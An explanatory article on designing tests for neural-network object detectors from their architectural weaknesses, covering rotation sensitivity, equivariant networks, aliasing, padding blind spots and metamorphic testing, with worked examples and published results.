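# Testing neural networks from the known weaknesses of their architecture

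## What it means to design a test from an architecture's weakness

An architecture-motivated test uses inputs chosen because a neural network's architecture, its fixed design, gives reason to expect the network to fail on them. The method comes from software testing. It matters most for networks in safety-related jobs, such as the object detectors that find cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in a self-driving car's camera images. It supplements the usual practice of measuring average accuracy on a large set of images kept out of training.

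A detector that finds nearly every car in ordinary street scenes can miss one of those same cars in a photograph of an accident where it lies on its roof. A tester who had read the design could have thought to try that photograph without ever running the network. Nothing in a conventional detector links the appearance of an upright car to that of an overturned one, so it detects the overturned car only if it happened to learn the connection in training.

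In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment close to this case. They placed 3D models of vehicles and street objects in random positions and showed the rendered pictures to an image classifier, a network that gives one label to a whole picture. The classifier recognised a school bus from the front but failed when the bus was upside down. YOLOv3, an object detector of the time, also failed on 75.5% of the poses that had defeated the classifier. Because these poses were already known failures, the figure is not a failure rate for poses in general. Later detectors had similar trouble. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024) shows four of them missing a cyclist and a contorted pedestrian in crash footage, though these are snapshots, and the sudden changes of scale in such footage may also have contributed.

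### What an object detector computes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the outputs on the training images are close to the right answers. The architecture, which training does not change, consists of the layers, the connections between them and the format of the output.

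Most detectors rely on an operation called convolution. It places a small grid of weights, say three by three, over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the nine products. It then moves the grid along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. This produces a new grid of numbers, which are high where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. Later layers apply the same operation to that result, combining edges into wheels and windows. Because the weights are the same at every position, moving a car to the left produces much the same numbers, also moved to the left. Rotating the car doesn't simply rotate the numbers, because the weights keep their original orientation.

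Detectors in the YOLO family output a list of boxes. *A Real-Time Wrong-Way Vehicle Detection Based on YOLO and Centroid Tracking* (2022) describes the format. The network divides the image into S × S cells and predicts B boxes for each cell. Each box consists of 5 + C numbers: four coordinates, one confidence score and a score for each of C classes. The program then drops boxes below a confidence threshold (0.5 in that system) and removes duplicates. Newer versions differ in the details but still use upright rectangles. For example, the road-camera system in *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) uses the recent YOLO26, which returns one upright box in image coordinates for each vehicle.

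To decide whether a detection counts, the tester compares its box with one that a person drew around the object. The tester computes their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's is 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 50 pixels, it is 0.33. If the class is right, the first detection counts under the common threshold of 0.5 and the second does not. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Mean average precision (mAP) combines the two into one score between 0 and 1, averaged over the classes.

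### Invariance and equivariance

Two formulas express what a network should do when its input changes. Write f for the network, x for an image and T for a change to the image, such as a shift or a turn. The network is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x),

so that the output stays the same. A classifier that answers "bus" should still answer "bus" when the bus is upside down. The network is equivariant to T if

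f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T′ is the matching change to the output. Shift a photograph 50 pixels to the right, and every box ought to move 50 pixels to the right. T acts on pixels and T′ on box coordinates, which is why they need separate symbols.

When an object in an image moves or turns, a detector should keep its class the same and update its box. Rotating a traffic light 20 pixels wide and 60 tall by 90 degrees about its centre makes the correct box 60 wide and 20 tall. If the detector recognises the light but returns a box of the old shape, its box and the correct one share 400 of the 2,000 pixels they cover together. The IoU is then 0.2, and the light counts as missed.

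### Why average accuracy can hide the failure

Suppose a set of held-out images contains 10,000 objects, of which 50, or 0.5%, are overturned vehicles. A detector with 90% recall on both the overturned vehicles and the other objects finds 9,000. If it misses every overturned vehicle but still finds 90% of the rest, it finds 8,955, and its recall is 89.55%. In general, if a share p of the objects is of the difficult kind and recall on the others is r, missing all the difficult ones lowers overall recall by p × r. The drop can never exceed p, here half a percentage point, and a difference that small is easy to attribute to chance.

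The same arithmetic applies to rare classes. *ROD-Dataset* (Zandi, Azami and colleagues, 2026) collects street images taken from a pedestrian's height to train detectors that warn people of obstacles. Fire hydrants make up 255 of its 40,195 labelled objects, about 0.6%. If the test images held hydrants in that proportion, a detector could miss every one and its overall recall would fall by at most about 0.6 percentage points. All six detectors in the comparison had a recall above 0.86, and the detector with the best mAP did not have the best recall. So Zandi and colleagues reported recall for each of the 25 classes.

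That remedy works for hydrants because "hydrant" is a class. An overturned car is labeled "car" like any other, so a table of results by class combines it with the upright ones. To find the failure, somebody has to suspect it first and then gather examples of overturned cars.

### Error guessing, defect-based testing and metamorphic testing

Software testers have long chosen inputs that they suspect will make a program fail. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of a professional certificate for testers, calls this error guessing. The tester anticipates errors from how the program has worked in the past, the mistakes its developers tend to make, and failures in similar programs. In a more methodical form, called a fault attack, the tester starts from a written list of possible defects and designs tests to expose them.

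Error guessing is limited because it depends on who is guessing. Holling (2016), in *Defect-based Quality Assurance with Defect Models*, reported a field study across several industries in which engineers estimated that 20% of their test cases came from knowledge of typical defects. They often ran such tests outside any test plan. In defect-based testing, engineers try to record this knowledge as explicit descriptions of defects, from which anyone can derive tests. The approach follows a definition from Pretschner (2017), in *Defect-based testing*: "A good test case reveals potential defects with good cost-effectiveness." The word "potential" matters because it allows a test to be good even if it finds no fault. An older view held that such a test is useless, which, as Holling pointed out, would mean that a correct program has no good tests.

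Boundary value testing is a familiar example. If a program should accept numbers up to 10, testers try 9, 10 and 11, because programmers often confuse "less than" with "less than or equal to". Holling classed this as failure-based testing, in which the test provokes a failure and the engineer still has to locate the fault behind it. Tests based on a network's architecture are also failure-based. If the network misses a car lying on its roof, that is a failure, but the engineer still has to find out whether the architecture is to blame.

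Any test also needs an expected answer, which is often hard to get for AI systems. ISO/IEC (2020), in a technical report on testing AI-based systems, calls this the test oracle problem and names it as the main challenge. One way around it is metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced for ordinary programs in *Metamorphic Testing*. For example, it may be impractical to directly check the answer of a program that computes the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way roads. But the shortest route must be the same length in both directions, so the tester runs the program both ways, and if the lengths differ, there is a bug. A rule like this, which links the outputs for two related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation.

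The relation need not be an equality. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, gave the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image. Even if nobody knows the full list of lesions, the output should still include every lesion found before when the tester attaches an unrelated region to the image. For detectors, the two formulas above are themselves metamorphic relations. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, used both on traffic light detectors. The output had to stay the same when they added snow or overexposure to a picture, and had to change to match when they moved the light, turned it or switched it from red to green.

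A metamorphic relation checks consistency, which is weaker than correctness. A detector that misses a car both when it is upright and when it is overturned satisfies the relation. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, 2026) reports the same effect in networks that plan how electricity grids run, where untrained networks can look consistent because their outputs hardly vary. Where labels exist, it is therefore better to transform the label along with the image and score the output against the transformed label.

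### Defect-based testing for machine learning

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, carried the defect-based approach over to machine learning. In its original form the approach has three parts. Defect classes describe kinds of deviation from the specification, such as division by zero. Defect models are instances of these classes, and they separate the inputs that lead to wrong behaviour from those that do not. A fitness function then scores how well a test case exposes defects. From this Sahu and Carlan derived a procedure for building test sets:

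1. Select a metric or method for judging the data, and identify the class of defect that it addresses.
2. Apply it to the test set, and collect new data if the result falls short of the target.
3. Measure the network's performance on the new data. A drop means that the new data expose defects.
4. Optionally, choose another metric and repeat.

They tried the procedure on two small cases. In the first, a network that recognises stop signs missed 3.33% of the signs in the original test images, which had no snow, and 32.6% with artificial snow added. In the second, a network that marks railway track in pictures from the driver's position was scored by mean IoU, here computed over pixels instead of boxes. Artificial fog lowered the score from 57.68% to 43.87%, and random pixel noise lowered it from 57.89% to below 5%.

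The railway case also shows how a coverage figure can mislead. The test set covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.71%) but contained no fog. The measure could not detect this gap because it only checked pairs of existing labels, and fog was not a label. Sahu and Carlan's method does not address the choice of metrics, and they observed that developers tend to use the ones they have tools for.

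Their defect classes, such as missing weather conditions, noise and inputs unlike the training set, come mostly from the data. One of their metrics measures which neurons are active, but that depends on the trained weights as much as on the design. An architecture-motivated test fits into the same scheme, but its defect class comes from an argument about the layers or the output format, which the tester can make before any data exist. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, a framework for testing combined image changes, likewise held that testing should cover the assumptions built into an architecture as well as those about the data. Their examples were small image shifts for convolutional networks and changes of word order for language networks.

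### Hard limits and tendencies

Some structural weaknesses are hard limits that hold whatever the weights are. A detector with a grid of 7 × 7 cells and two boxes per cell can output 98 boxes, so in a photograph of 200 birds it must leave at least 102 without a box. Detectors that output only upright boxes have another hard limit. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) describes cameras that measure litter in rivers from the detector's boxes. If a bottle 24 cm long and 6 cm wide floats at 45 degrees in the picture, the tightest upright box around it is a square with sides of about 21 cm, which makes the bottle too short and far too wide. More training cannot correct this error, but changing to an architecture that outputs rotated boxes can.

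Most weaknesses are tendencies that the architecture makes likely and that training can reduce or remove. Sensitivity to rotation is one example. Of the twelve image changes that Lu and colleagues tried on four detectors, turning the traffic lights by 90 degrees did the most damage, lowering mAP by an average of 63.9%. YOLOv5's mAP on one of the two datasets fell from 0.615 to 0.172. When they retrained the detectors with some turned lights among the training images, average mAP on turned lights rose by 210.5% on one dataset and 118.7% on the other, with little change on the original images. Some of the initial fall may be due to the cutting and pasting used to turn the lights, since many of the edited pictures looked unnatural, but the recovery shows that these architectures can represent a turned light.

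Training does not always carry over so well. When Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their 3D objects to the training images, the classifier improved little on other objects of the same classes. Architecture alone also does not determine a network's inductive biases, which are the factors other than data that influence what it learns. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) notes that one architecture can have very different biases depending on the weights from which training starts.

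An architecture can also guarantee a good property, which is the opposite of a hard limit. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair reserve the term "built-in equivariance" for a property that holds at every setting of the weights. A quick check, which they used, is to give the architecture random weights and test the relation. A single violation proves that the design does not guarantee the property, but a pass does not prove that it does. A violation with random weights does not prove a hard limit either, because training might still produce the right behaviour. It did not in the two trained networks they examined, where the overall result on all thirteen relations was the same as with random weights.

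The amount of testing a weakness needs depends on whether it is a hard limit or a tendency. A tester can often work out a hard limit on paper, and it then applies to every retrained version of the network. The tester needs to measure a tendency on the trained network, and again after each retraining.

### The steps of the task

For the car on its roof, the work runs in this order:

1. Find the weakness. Go through the architecture and write down which inputs it should handle badly and why, and whether each case is a hard limit or a tendency. Here the reason is that convolution does not link upright and turned shapes.
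2. State the requirement. Decide whether such inputs fall within the operational design domain, the stated conditions of use, and what the correct output is. Overturned cars do occur on motorways, and the detector should report a car, with a box around it as it lies.
3. Make the images. Photograph, render or edit overturned cars, and pair each picture with an upright version that is otherwise as similar as possible.
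4. Score the results. Compute recall at a fixed IoU threshold for the upright and the overturned cars separately, and compare the two.
5. Check the cause. Overturned cars are rare in training images as well as awkward for convolution, so a gap in recall fits either explanation. Retrain with overturned cars, or swap the suspect component for another while keeping the training data the same, and see whether the gap closes.

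## Why convolutional detectors are sensitive to rotation

When an object shifts within an image, a convolutional layer's output shifts with it, but when the object rotates, the output generally does not rotate to match. This is because the layer applies its filter, a small grid of weights, in a fixed orientation. A short calculation proves this and identifies the few filters whose output does rotate with the object.

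### One filter, shifted and turned

Write I(q) for the brightness of the image at pixel q, and w for the filter. The layer's output at position p is

(I ⋆ w)(p) = Σ I(q) w(q − p),

where the sum runs over all pixels q. If the image shifts by t, pixel q takes the brightness that q − t had before, and the output becomes

Σ I(q − t) w(q − p) = Σ I(q) w(q − (p − t)) = (I ⋆ w)(p − t).

Shifting an image by t before convolving it only relabels the pixels in the sum, so the result is the original output shifted by t, apart from edge effects. Convolution therefore commutes with translation, meaning the order of the two operations doesn't matter.

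Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, carried out the same calculation for a rotation R about the centre. Pixel q now takes the brightness that R⁻¹q had before, and relabelling gives

Σ I(R⁻¹q) w(q − p) = Σ I(q) w(R(q − R⁻¹p)).

The right-hand side is the original image convolved with a copy of the filter turned the opposite way, with the result rotated afterwards. This equals the rotated original output only if turning the filter leaves it unchanged. An image that is black except for one bright pixel at the centre shows why this condition is necessary. Rotating the image leaves it unchanged, so the layer's output also stays the same. But that output is a copy of the filter turned by 180 degrees, and rotating the output changes it unless the filter is unchanged by the same rotation.

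For a numerical example, take a 3 by 3 filter in which every row is (−1, 0, 1). It detects vertical edges that are brighter on the right. On a patch in which every row is (0, 0, 1), each row contributes 1 and the response is 3. Turn the patch by 90 degrees anticlockwise, and its top row becomes (1, 1, 1) and the other two rows become zeros. The top row contributes −1 + 0 + 1, so the response is 0, although the patch contains the same nine brightness values as before. Moving the three bright pixels around the rim of the patch in steps of 45 degrees gives the full pattern:

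| Turn of the patch | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the filter | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Response with negative values set to zero | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters because most networks set negative values to zero after each convolution. A rotation of 45 degrees weakens the signal from this filter, and a rotation of 90 degrees or more removes it.

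A filter with rows (0, 1, 0), (1, −4, 1) and (0, 1, 0) is unchanged by a quarter turn, so it gives 1 on both the original patch and the patch turned by 90 degrees. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one. A network made only of such filters would be robust to quarter turns but would lose much of the information about shape. Cohen and Welling similarly noted that invariant features in general do not show whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement.

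### Deeper layers and pooling

The first layer of a trained network usually contains filters for both vertical and horizontal edges, since ordinary photographs are full of both, so it can still detect these edges after a quarter turn. But the turn can disrupt the second layer, which has a separate grid of weights for each of the first layer's output maps. Suppose one second-layer filter detects the top left corner of a window by combining a vertical edge on the left with a horizontal edge above. After a quarter turn, the vertical edge is horizontal, so its signal appears in a different map and at a different place, where the filter has the wrong weights for it. To detect the turned corner, the network needs another second-layer filter, then a third-layer filter that uses it, and so on up to filters for wheels and whole cars. Photographs contain edges at many angles but seldom show overturned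 cars, so the missing rotated filters are most likely to be in the later layers.

Shibata, Tanaka and Okutomi tested the extent of this effect in *Robustizing Object Detection Networks Using Augmented Feature Pooling*. They rotated photographs of everyday scenes, ran them through a detector's backbone (the layers that turn the image into feature maps), rotated the maps back and passed them to the layers that output the boxes. Accuracy fell steeply with both a standard convolutional backbone and a transformer backbone. It would have barely changed if the backbones were equivariant.

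Many networks also contain pooling layers. *Geometry and Transformations in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jakab, 2016) describes the usual kind, max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, for example two by two positions. If an edge moves by one pixel, its response often stays in the same neighbourhood and the pooled value doesn't change. Pooling therefore makes a network tolerant of small deformations, including small tilts. When an object turns by an angle θ about its centre, a point at distance d from the centre moves by 2d sin(θ/2). A point 100 pixels out moves about 9 pixels at 5 degrees and 141 pixels at 90 degrees. Detectors commonly shrink the image 32-fold by their coarsest map, so each cell in that map is 32 pixels across. The 5-degree turn moves the point by about a quarter of a cell, and the 90-degree turn moves it by more than four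 cells.

Larger pooling neighbourhoods would not solve the problem. Pooling takes the maximum of one filter's responses at neighbouring positions, so if the filter gives 0 everywhere on a rotated edge, the maximum is also 0.

### What training adds

An ordinary convolutional network can still learn the missing filters. Cohen and Welling noted that if it learns rotated copies of the same filter, its stack of maps is equivariant as a whole, even though no single map is. They also cited Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that AlexNet, an early image classifier, had learned features equivariant to rotation without being designed to. Convolutional networks therefore tend to be sensitive to rotation but do not have to be, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' traffic light detectors recovering after retraining. But an ordinary network has to learn each orientation with separate weights and from separate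 examples. Whether it does so depends on the training images, including any rotated copies that the training program adds.

By default, a current and widely used program adds none. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, gives these default settings for augmentation:

| Change to the training images | Default |
|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0 degrees (off) |
| Up-down flip | probability 0 (off) |
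| Left-right flip | probability 0.5 |
| Random shift | up to 10% of the image size |
| Random resizing | by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5 |

These values are the defaults, according to Ultralytics' *Configuration* page. With them, a YOLO26 model trained on street photographs sees shifted, resized and mirrored cars, nearly all upright. The shifts add variation that convolution already handles well, while rotated objects remain as rare as in the original photographs.

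The default is reasonable for many uses. Ultralytics recommends rotation where objects can have any orientation, as in drone images, and up-down flips where they can be upside down, as on conveyor belts. In object detection, rotation can also make the labels looser, because they are upright boxes. If a car's box is 200 by 100 pixels and the image turns by 45 degrees, the upright box around the turned one measures 212 by 212 pixels. This is 2.25 times the original area, and much of it is background. Shibata and colleagues found that augmentation helped their detector when they used only the four quarter turns, at which the boxes stay tight, but not when they used 8 or 16 evenly spaced angles.

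An up-down flip combined with a left-right flip is a half turn. Setting both probabilities to 0.5 would therefore rotate about a quarter of the training images this way without loosening their bounding boxes. Rotation settings in other tools may not turn images this far. According to Roboflow's *Rotation Augmentation*, a guide to a common tool for preparing training images, the default limit is 15 degrees and the maximum is 45, which covers a tilted camera but not a car on its side or roof.

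### Building the symmetry into the network

Cohen and Welling's group-equivariant networks contain the rotated filters by design. In mathematics a group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the four quarter turns together with all shifts. For this group, the network works as follows:

1. The first layer makes four copies of each filter, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and applies all four to the image. The copies share one set of weights, so whatever training teaches one of them, it teaches all four.
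2. Each filter now produces four maps. With the edge filter from above, the four responses to the original patch are 3, 0, −3 and 0. For the patch turned by 90 degrees they are 0, 3, 0 and −3, which are the same numbers moved along by one place.
3. In later layers, each filter has four slices, one for each orientation in the layer below. To turn such a filter, the network turns every slice and also moves the slices along by one place. This preserves the pattern from step 2 through any number of layers.
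4. At the end, the network takes the largest of the four values at each position. In the example this is 3 for both patches, so the pooled result no longer depends on the quarter turn.

A network that applies each filter at several orientations works better if it pools over those orientations late. Cohen and Welling compared three networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of the digits. A version that applied each filter at four orientations and pooled over them after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that pooled only after the last convolution misclassified 2.28%. Early pooling discards the relative orientation of the parts, which later layers need. The best network had about as many weights as the ordinary one because it used half as many filters per layer.

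*Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) presents Kondor and Trivedi's theorem that a network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has the structure of a convolution over that group.

For the four quarter turns, the guarantee holds whatever the weights are. It has several gaps:

- **Angles in between.** A square grid of pixels fits onto itself only after a quarter turn. At 30 or 45 degrees the computer has to estimate new pixel values from their neighbours, and a network with four orientations has no copy of the filter at that angle. Using eight orientations narrows the gaps without closing them.
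- **Downsampling and image borders.** Detectors usually shrink their maps by computing the output only at every second position. On a row of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, this selects 0, 2, 4 and 6. After a half turn, it selects the places that used to be 7, 5, 3 and 1, so the layer samples different parts of the picture. With seven positions the selection is the same both ways. At angles other than quarter turns, the corners of the picture also leave the frame and filler takes their place.
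- **Out-of-plane rotation.** Turning a photograph rearranges its pixels. Tipping a real car over can expose its underside, which no rotation of the original picture contains.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the downsampling gap in *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*. They built two versions of a detector called MessDet, both with eight filter orientations. One version had an extra layer that gave every map an odd size before it was halved, which restored exact equivariance. On DOTA-v1.0, a standard set of aerial photographs, the exact version reached an mAP of 79.12% and the approximate one 78.45%. RTMDet, the conventional detector on which they based the design, reached 78.85% with 52.3 million weights, against 18.1 million for the exact version. These scores are close, but when Wu and colleagues rotated the validation images, MessDet was more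 robust than RTMDet. RTMDet lost accuracy even at exact multiples of 90 degrees, where rotation destroys no information, and even though aerial photographs show objects facing in all directions.

In *R2Det*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that exact symmetry is the wrong assumption for everyday scenes because real objects rarely have it. They let each rotated filter deviate from its exact position by a small learned amount. Such a network needs the same rotation tests as a conventional one, because the deviation removes the guarantee that exact symmetry provides.

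### A recent rotation-equivariant detector

Detectors of this kind have mostly been used on aerial images. *ReDet* (2021) was an early example. *S3E-Det* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent one, designed for aerial images with more than the usual three colour bands. It uses four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and outputs rotated boxes. It computes the class scores from values pooled over the four orientations, so the scores stay the same when the image turns. It computes the angle of the box from the unpooled values, so the angle turns with the image.

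On MODA, a set of 14,041 images with eight colour bands, S3E-Det reached an mAP of 54.0% with 2.4 million weights. OSSDet, a conventional detector designed for such images, reached 42.7% with 36.5 million. Other new components contributed to S3E-Det's higher score, but adding rotated filters alone to a plain detector raised mAP from 43.3% to 47.7%. That gain does not measure robustness to rotation, because sharing weights between orientations can help on upright objects too. For example, Cohen and Welling reduced error rates on a set of small photographs in which most objects are upright. Rotated filters also add computing time. On a small single-board computer, the version with one orientation took 28 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for four orientations and 181 for eight. Going from four to eight did not improve mAP.

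More useful to a tester is what happened at each angle. Zhang and colleagues turned one validation image in steps of 30 degrees and compared the detections with those on the unturned image, after turning the boxes to match. A discrepancy of 0 means identical detections and 1 means that none matched:

| Turn of the image | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
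| Discrepancy | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The guarantee works at quarter turns but gives almost no protection 30 degrees away from them. Resampling the pixels changed the picture by only about 1.4%, too little to explain this. The small errors that remain at quarter turns arise mainly when the program converts the network's output into boxes, a step the guarantee doesn't cover. An earlier detector by the same team, whose design is set out in *Fully Rotation-Equivariant Spectral-Spatial Learning for Multispectral Object Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), has one more exception. It combines angle estimates from the four orientations, and the result is ambiguous when these cancel out.

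One image cannot show how large the errors usually are. Across the whole validation set, S3E-Det's accuracy also recovered at quarter turns, and two conventional detectors lost more accuracy than it did at the angles in between.

### What a tester can predict

For a conventional detector trained mostly on upright objects, recall should be highest at 0 degrees and fall gradually as the object tilts. It should fall about equally in both directions, because left-right flips during training turn every clockwise tilt into an anticlockwise one.

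Recall should be lowest near 135 and 225 degrees rather than at 180, at least for objects such as vehicles and traffic lights, whose edges are mostly horizontal and vertical. At 135 and 225 degrees the objects are far from upright and their edges are diagonal. At 90 and 180 degrees the edges are again horizontal or vertical, so the early layers have well-trained filters for them. Some filters are unchanged by a half turn, such as one with rows (−1, 2, −1), which detects thin vertical lines. Jakab found a similar pattern in networks trained to judge whether two pictures showed the same polygon. The networks made the fewest errors when the polygons were aligned, and errors also dipped at 90 and 180 degrees, although the differences were small in standard networks.

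Other designs and training settings move the weak points:

| Detector and training | Recall should be highest at | Recall should be lowest near |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no rotation | 0° | 135° and 225° |
| Conventional, random rotation up to 15° | −15° to 15° | 135° and 225° |
| Conventional, up-down and left-right flips | 0° and 180° | angles between 45° and 135°, and between 225° and 315° |
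| Conventional, random rotation over the full circle | about the same at all angles | 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° if the IoU threshold is strict, because of loose training boxes |
| Equivariant to quarter turns, trained on upright objects | 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° equally | 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° |

Two further predictions serve as controls. Moving an upright object across the image should change recall very little, even when its pixels move as far as they would in a half turn. Rotating an object that looks the same from every angle, such as a ball, should have almost no effect. If a detector trained with the default settings finds cars equally well at every angle, and its training photographs did not include many rotated cars, then the explanation based on convolution is wrong for that detector.

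## Finding weaknesses by going through a detector's components

The predictions about rotation came from a single component, the convolutional layer. A detector has several others, and a tester can examine each of them in much the same way. List the components in the order in which they process an image, and ask of each one:

- What information does it discard? If two images differ only in the discarded part, every later component receives the same numbers for both.
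- What regularity does it assume? Images that break the assumption are candidates for a test.
- What fixed number does it contain? A grid size, a threshold or a maximum has a boundary, and the tester can place images on both sides of it.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how a weakness becomes dangerous, following ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. The weakness has no effect until a triggering condition occurs in the scene. The network's output is then wrong, and the vehicle may behave dangerously. The answers to the three questions should help the tester find images that contain such a condition.

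### Resizing and downsampling

Most detectors first resize the image. The original YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels. In a photograph 1,920 pixels wide, this narrows a pedestrian from 30 pixels to 7. A test for small objects should therefore record each object's size after resizing.

The network then shrinks its own maps, usually by half at a time. Keeping every second position works well for patterns that vary slowly across the map. Finer patterns come out distorted, an effect known as aliasing, which also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gave a small example with max-pooling, which here keeps the larger value of each pair:

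| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Shifted by one place | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Shifted by two places | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |

A shift of one place turns an alternating output into a constant one. A shift of two places moves the output by one place, as equivariance requires. Each further halving doubles the shift needed. For a map 32 times smaller than the image, equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, or one in 1,024 of the possible whole-pixel shifts. The earlier proof that convolution commutes with translation doesn't apply here, because it relies on the layer computing an output at every position.

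Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the effect on image classifiers by shifting 1,000 photographs by one pixel and counting how often the top answer changed. The result depended on how they made the shift. With one version of ResNet-50, a common classifier, the answer changed for 14% of images when they moved the crop taken from a larger photograph, and for 29% when they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it there. Another software package's version of ResNet-50 gave 6% and 20%. The photographs on black backgrounds looked less like the training images, and Azulay and Weiss argued that augmentation teaches a network to tolerate shifts only in images that resemble its training images.

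For detectors, Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, designed a test that also takes the boxes into account. They placed each photograph at four positions in a slightly larger black frame, at most one pixel apart in each direction, and ran the detector on all four. For each photograph they then picked the position that most lowered the average precision over the whole set, and separately the position that most raised it. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the scores in percent were:

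| Detector | Unshifted | Worst positions | Best positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

The unshifted score lies roughly midway between the extremes, so small shifts do not lower accuracy on average, but they do make individual detections unreliable. A single mAP figure cannot show this. The gap is larger than random shifts would produce because the method selects the extremes. On 100 photographs with shifts of up to 15 pixels, RetinaNet's gap grew to 21.5 points, but the method was then choosing among 256 positions for each photograph.

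To reduce aliasing, Zhang blurred each map slightly before shrinking it. In the example above, this changes the first two outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together. When Manfredi and Wang retrained two detectors with this change, the gap fell from 5.1 to 3.4 points for RetinaNet and from 6.4 to 4.6 for Faster R-CNN. Aliasing therefore explains part of the instability but probably not all of it.

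More recent networks have the same weakness. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large networks trained on huge image collections. For about 40% of test images, a one-pixel shift could change which other image was ranked most similar. The predicted label was more stable. For DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change it in under 7% of images.

Redesigned networks can come close to guaranteeing that a small shift won't change their answers. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) raised the share of unchanged answers after half-pixel shifts from 82.0% to 98.7% in a small transformer, with almost no change in accuracy. Their shifts were cyclic, so pixels that left one edge came back at the opposite edge, whereas a moving camera brings new pixels into the picture. Shifman and Weiss found that a convolutional network built to withstand cyclic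 shifts still failed on realistic one-pixel shifts 11% of the time.

A realistic way to test a detector is to slide a crop across a larger photograph, one pixel at a time from 0 to 32, and record each object's confidence score. If aliasing causes the score to change, the score should dip and then recover when the shift is a multiple of the downsampling factor. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) shows this pattern in classifiers, with accuracy peaking exactly where the shift matched the pooling step. Dips that stay at fixed places in the picture, regardless of the downsampling factor, suggest that padding is the cause.

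### Padding at the image border

A 3 by 3 filter centred on a pixel at the edge extends beyond the picture. To keep the map the same size, most networks surround it with a border of zeros, called padding. The filters process these zeros as if they were part of the scene.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, traced a failure to this step. A traffic light detector gave a small but clearly visible light a high score in one video frame and missed it in the next. The main difference was that the light had moved slightly up or down in the picture as the car drove on.

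The first input to the detector was an image consisting only of zeros. Since this image has no content, any differences between positions in the middle of a feature map must come from the network itself. The average of the second layer's feature maps was constant except for a border one position wide. The border grew thicker in later layers, and by the eighth it had produced lines that spread inwards. Because of these lines, the detector favoured the answer "background" in a band near the top of the image.

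Alsallakh and colleagues then made a series of images, each with one traffic light at a different place, and mapped the detector's score for each position. The detector missed the light exactly where it lay in the band. In a real street scene, a light inside the band scored 7%, and moving the whole scene up or down restored a high score.

Uneven padding makes the problem worse. When a filter three positions wide moves in steps of two along a row of eight positions with one zero added at each end, it covers the zero on the left but stops before it reaches the one on the right. With nine positions, it covers both. In a network with five such layers, the padding is even only if the image size is one more than a multiple of 32. The traditional size for classifiers, 224 pixels, is not. When Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers at 225 pixels without adding any image information,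 accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. An input of 640 pixels, common for detectors, also causes uneven padding if the network has such layers.

The architecture tends to produce blind spots, but their position and strength depend on the weights. Changing the padding can remove them. When Alsallakh and colleagues filled the border with a mirror image of the nearby values, the detector found lights in the former blind spot even before retraining. Retraining with mirror padding raised average precision from 49.58% to 57% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 3.7% to 8.44% at 0.75.

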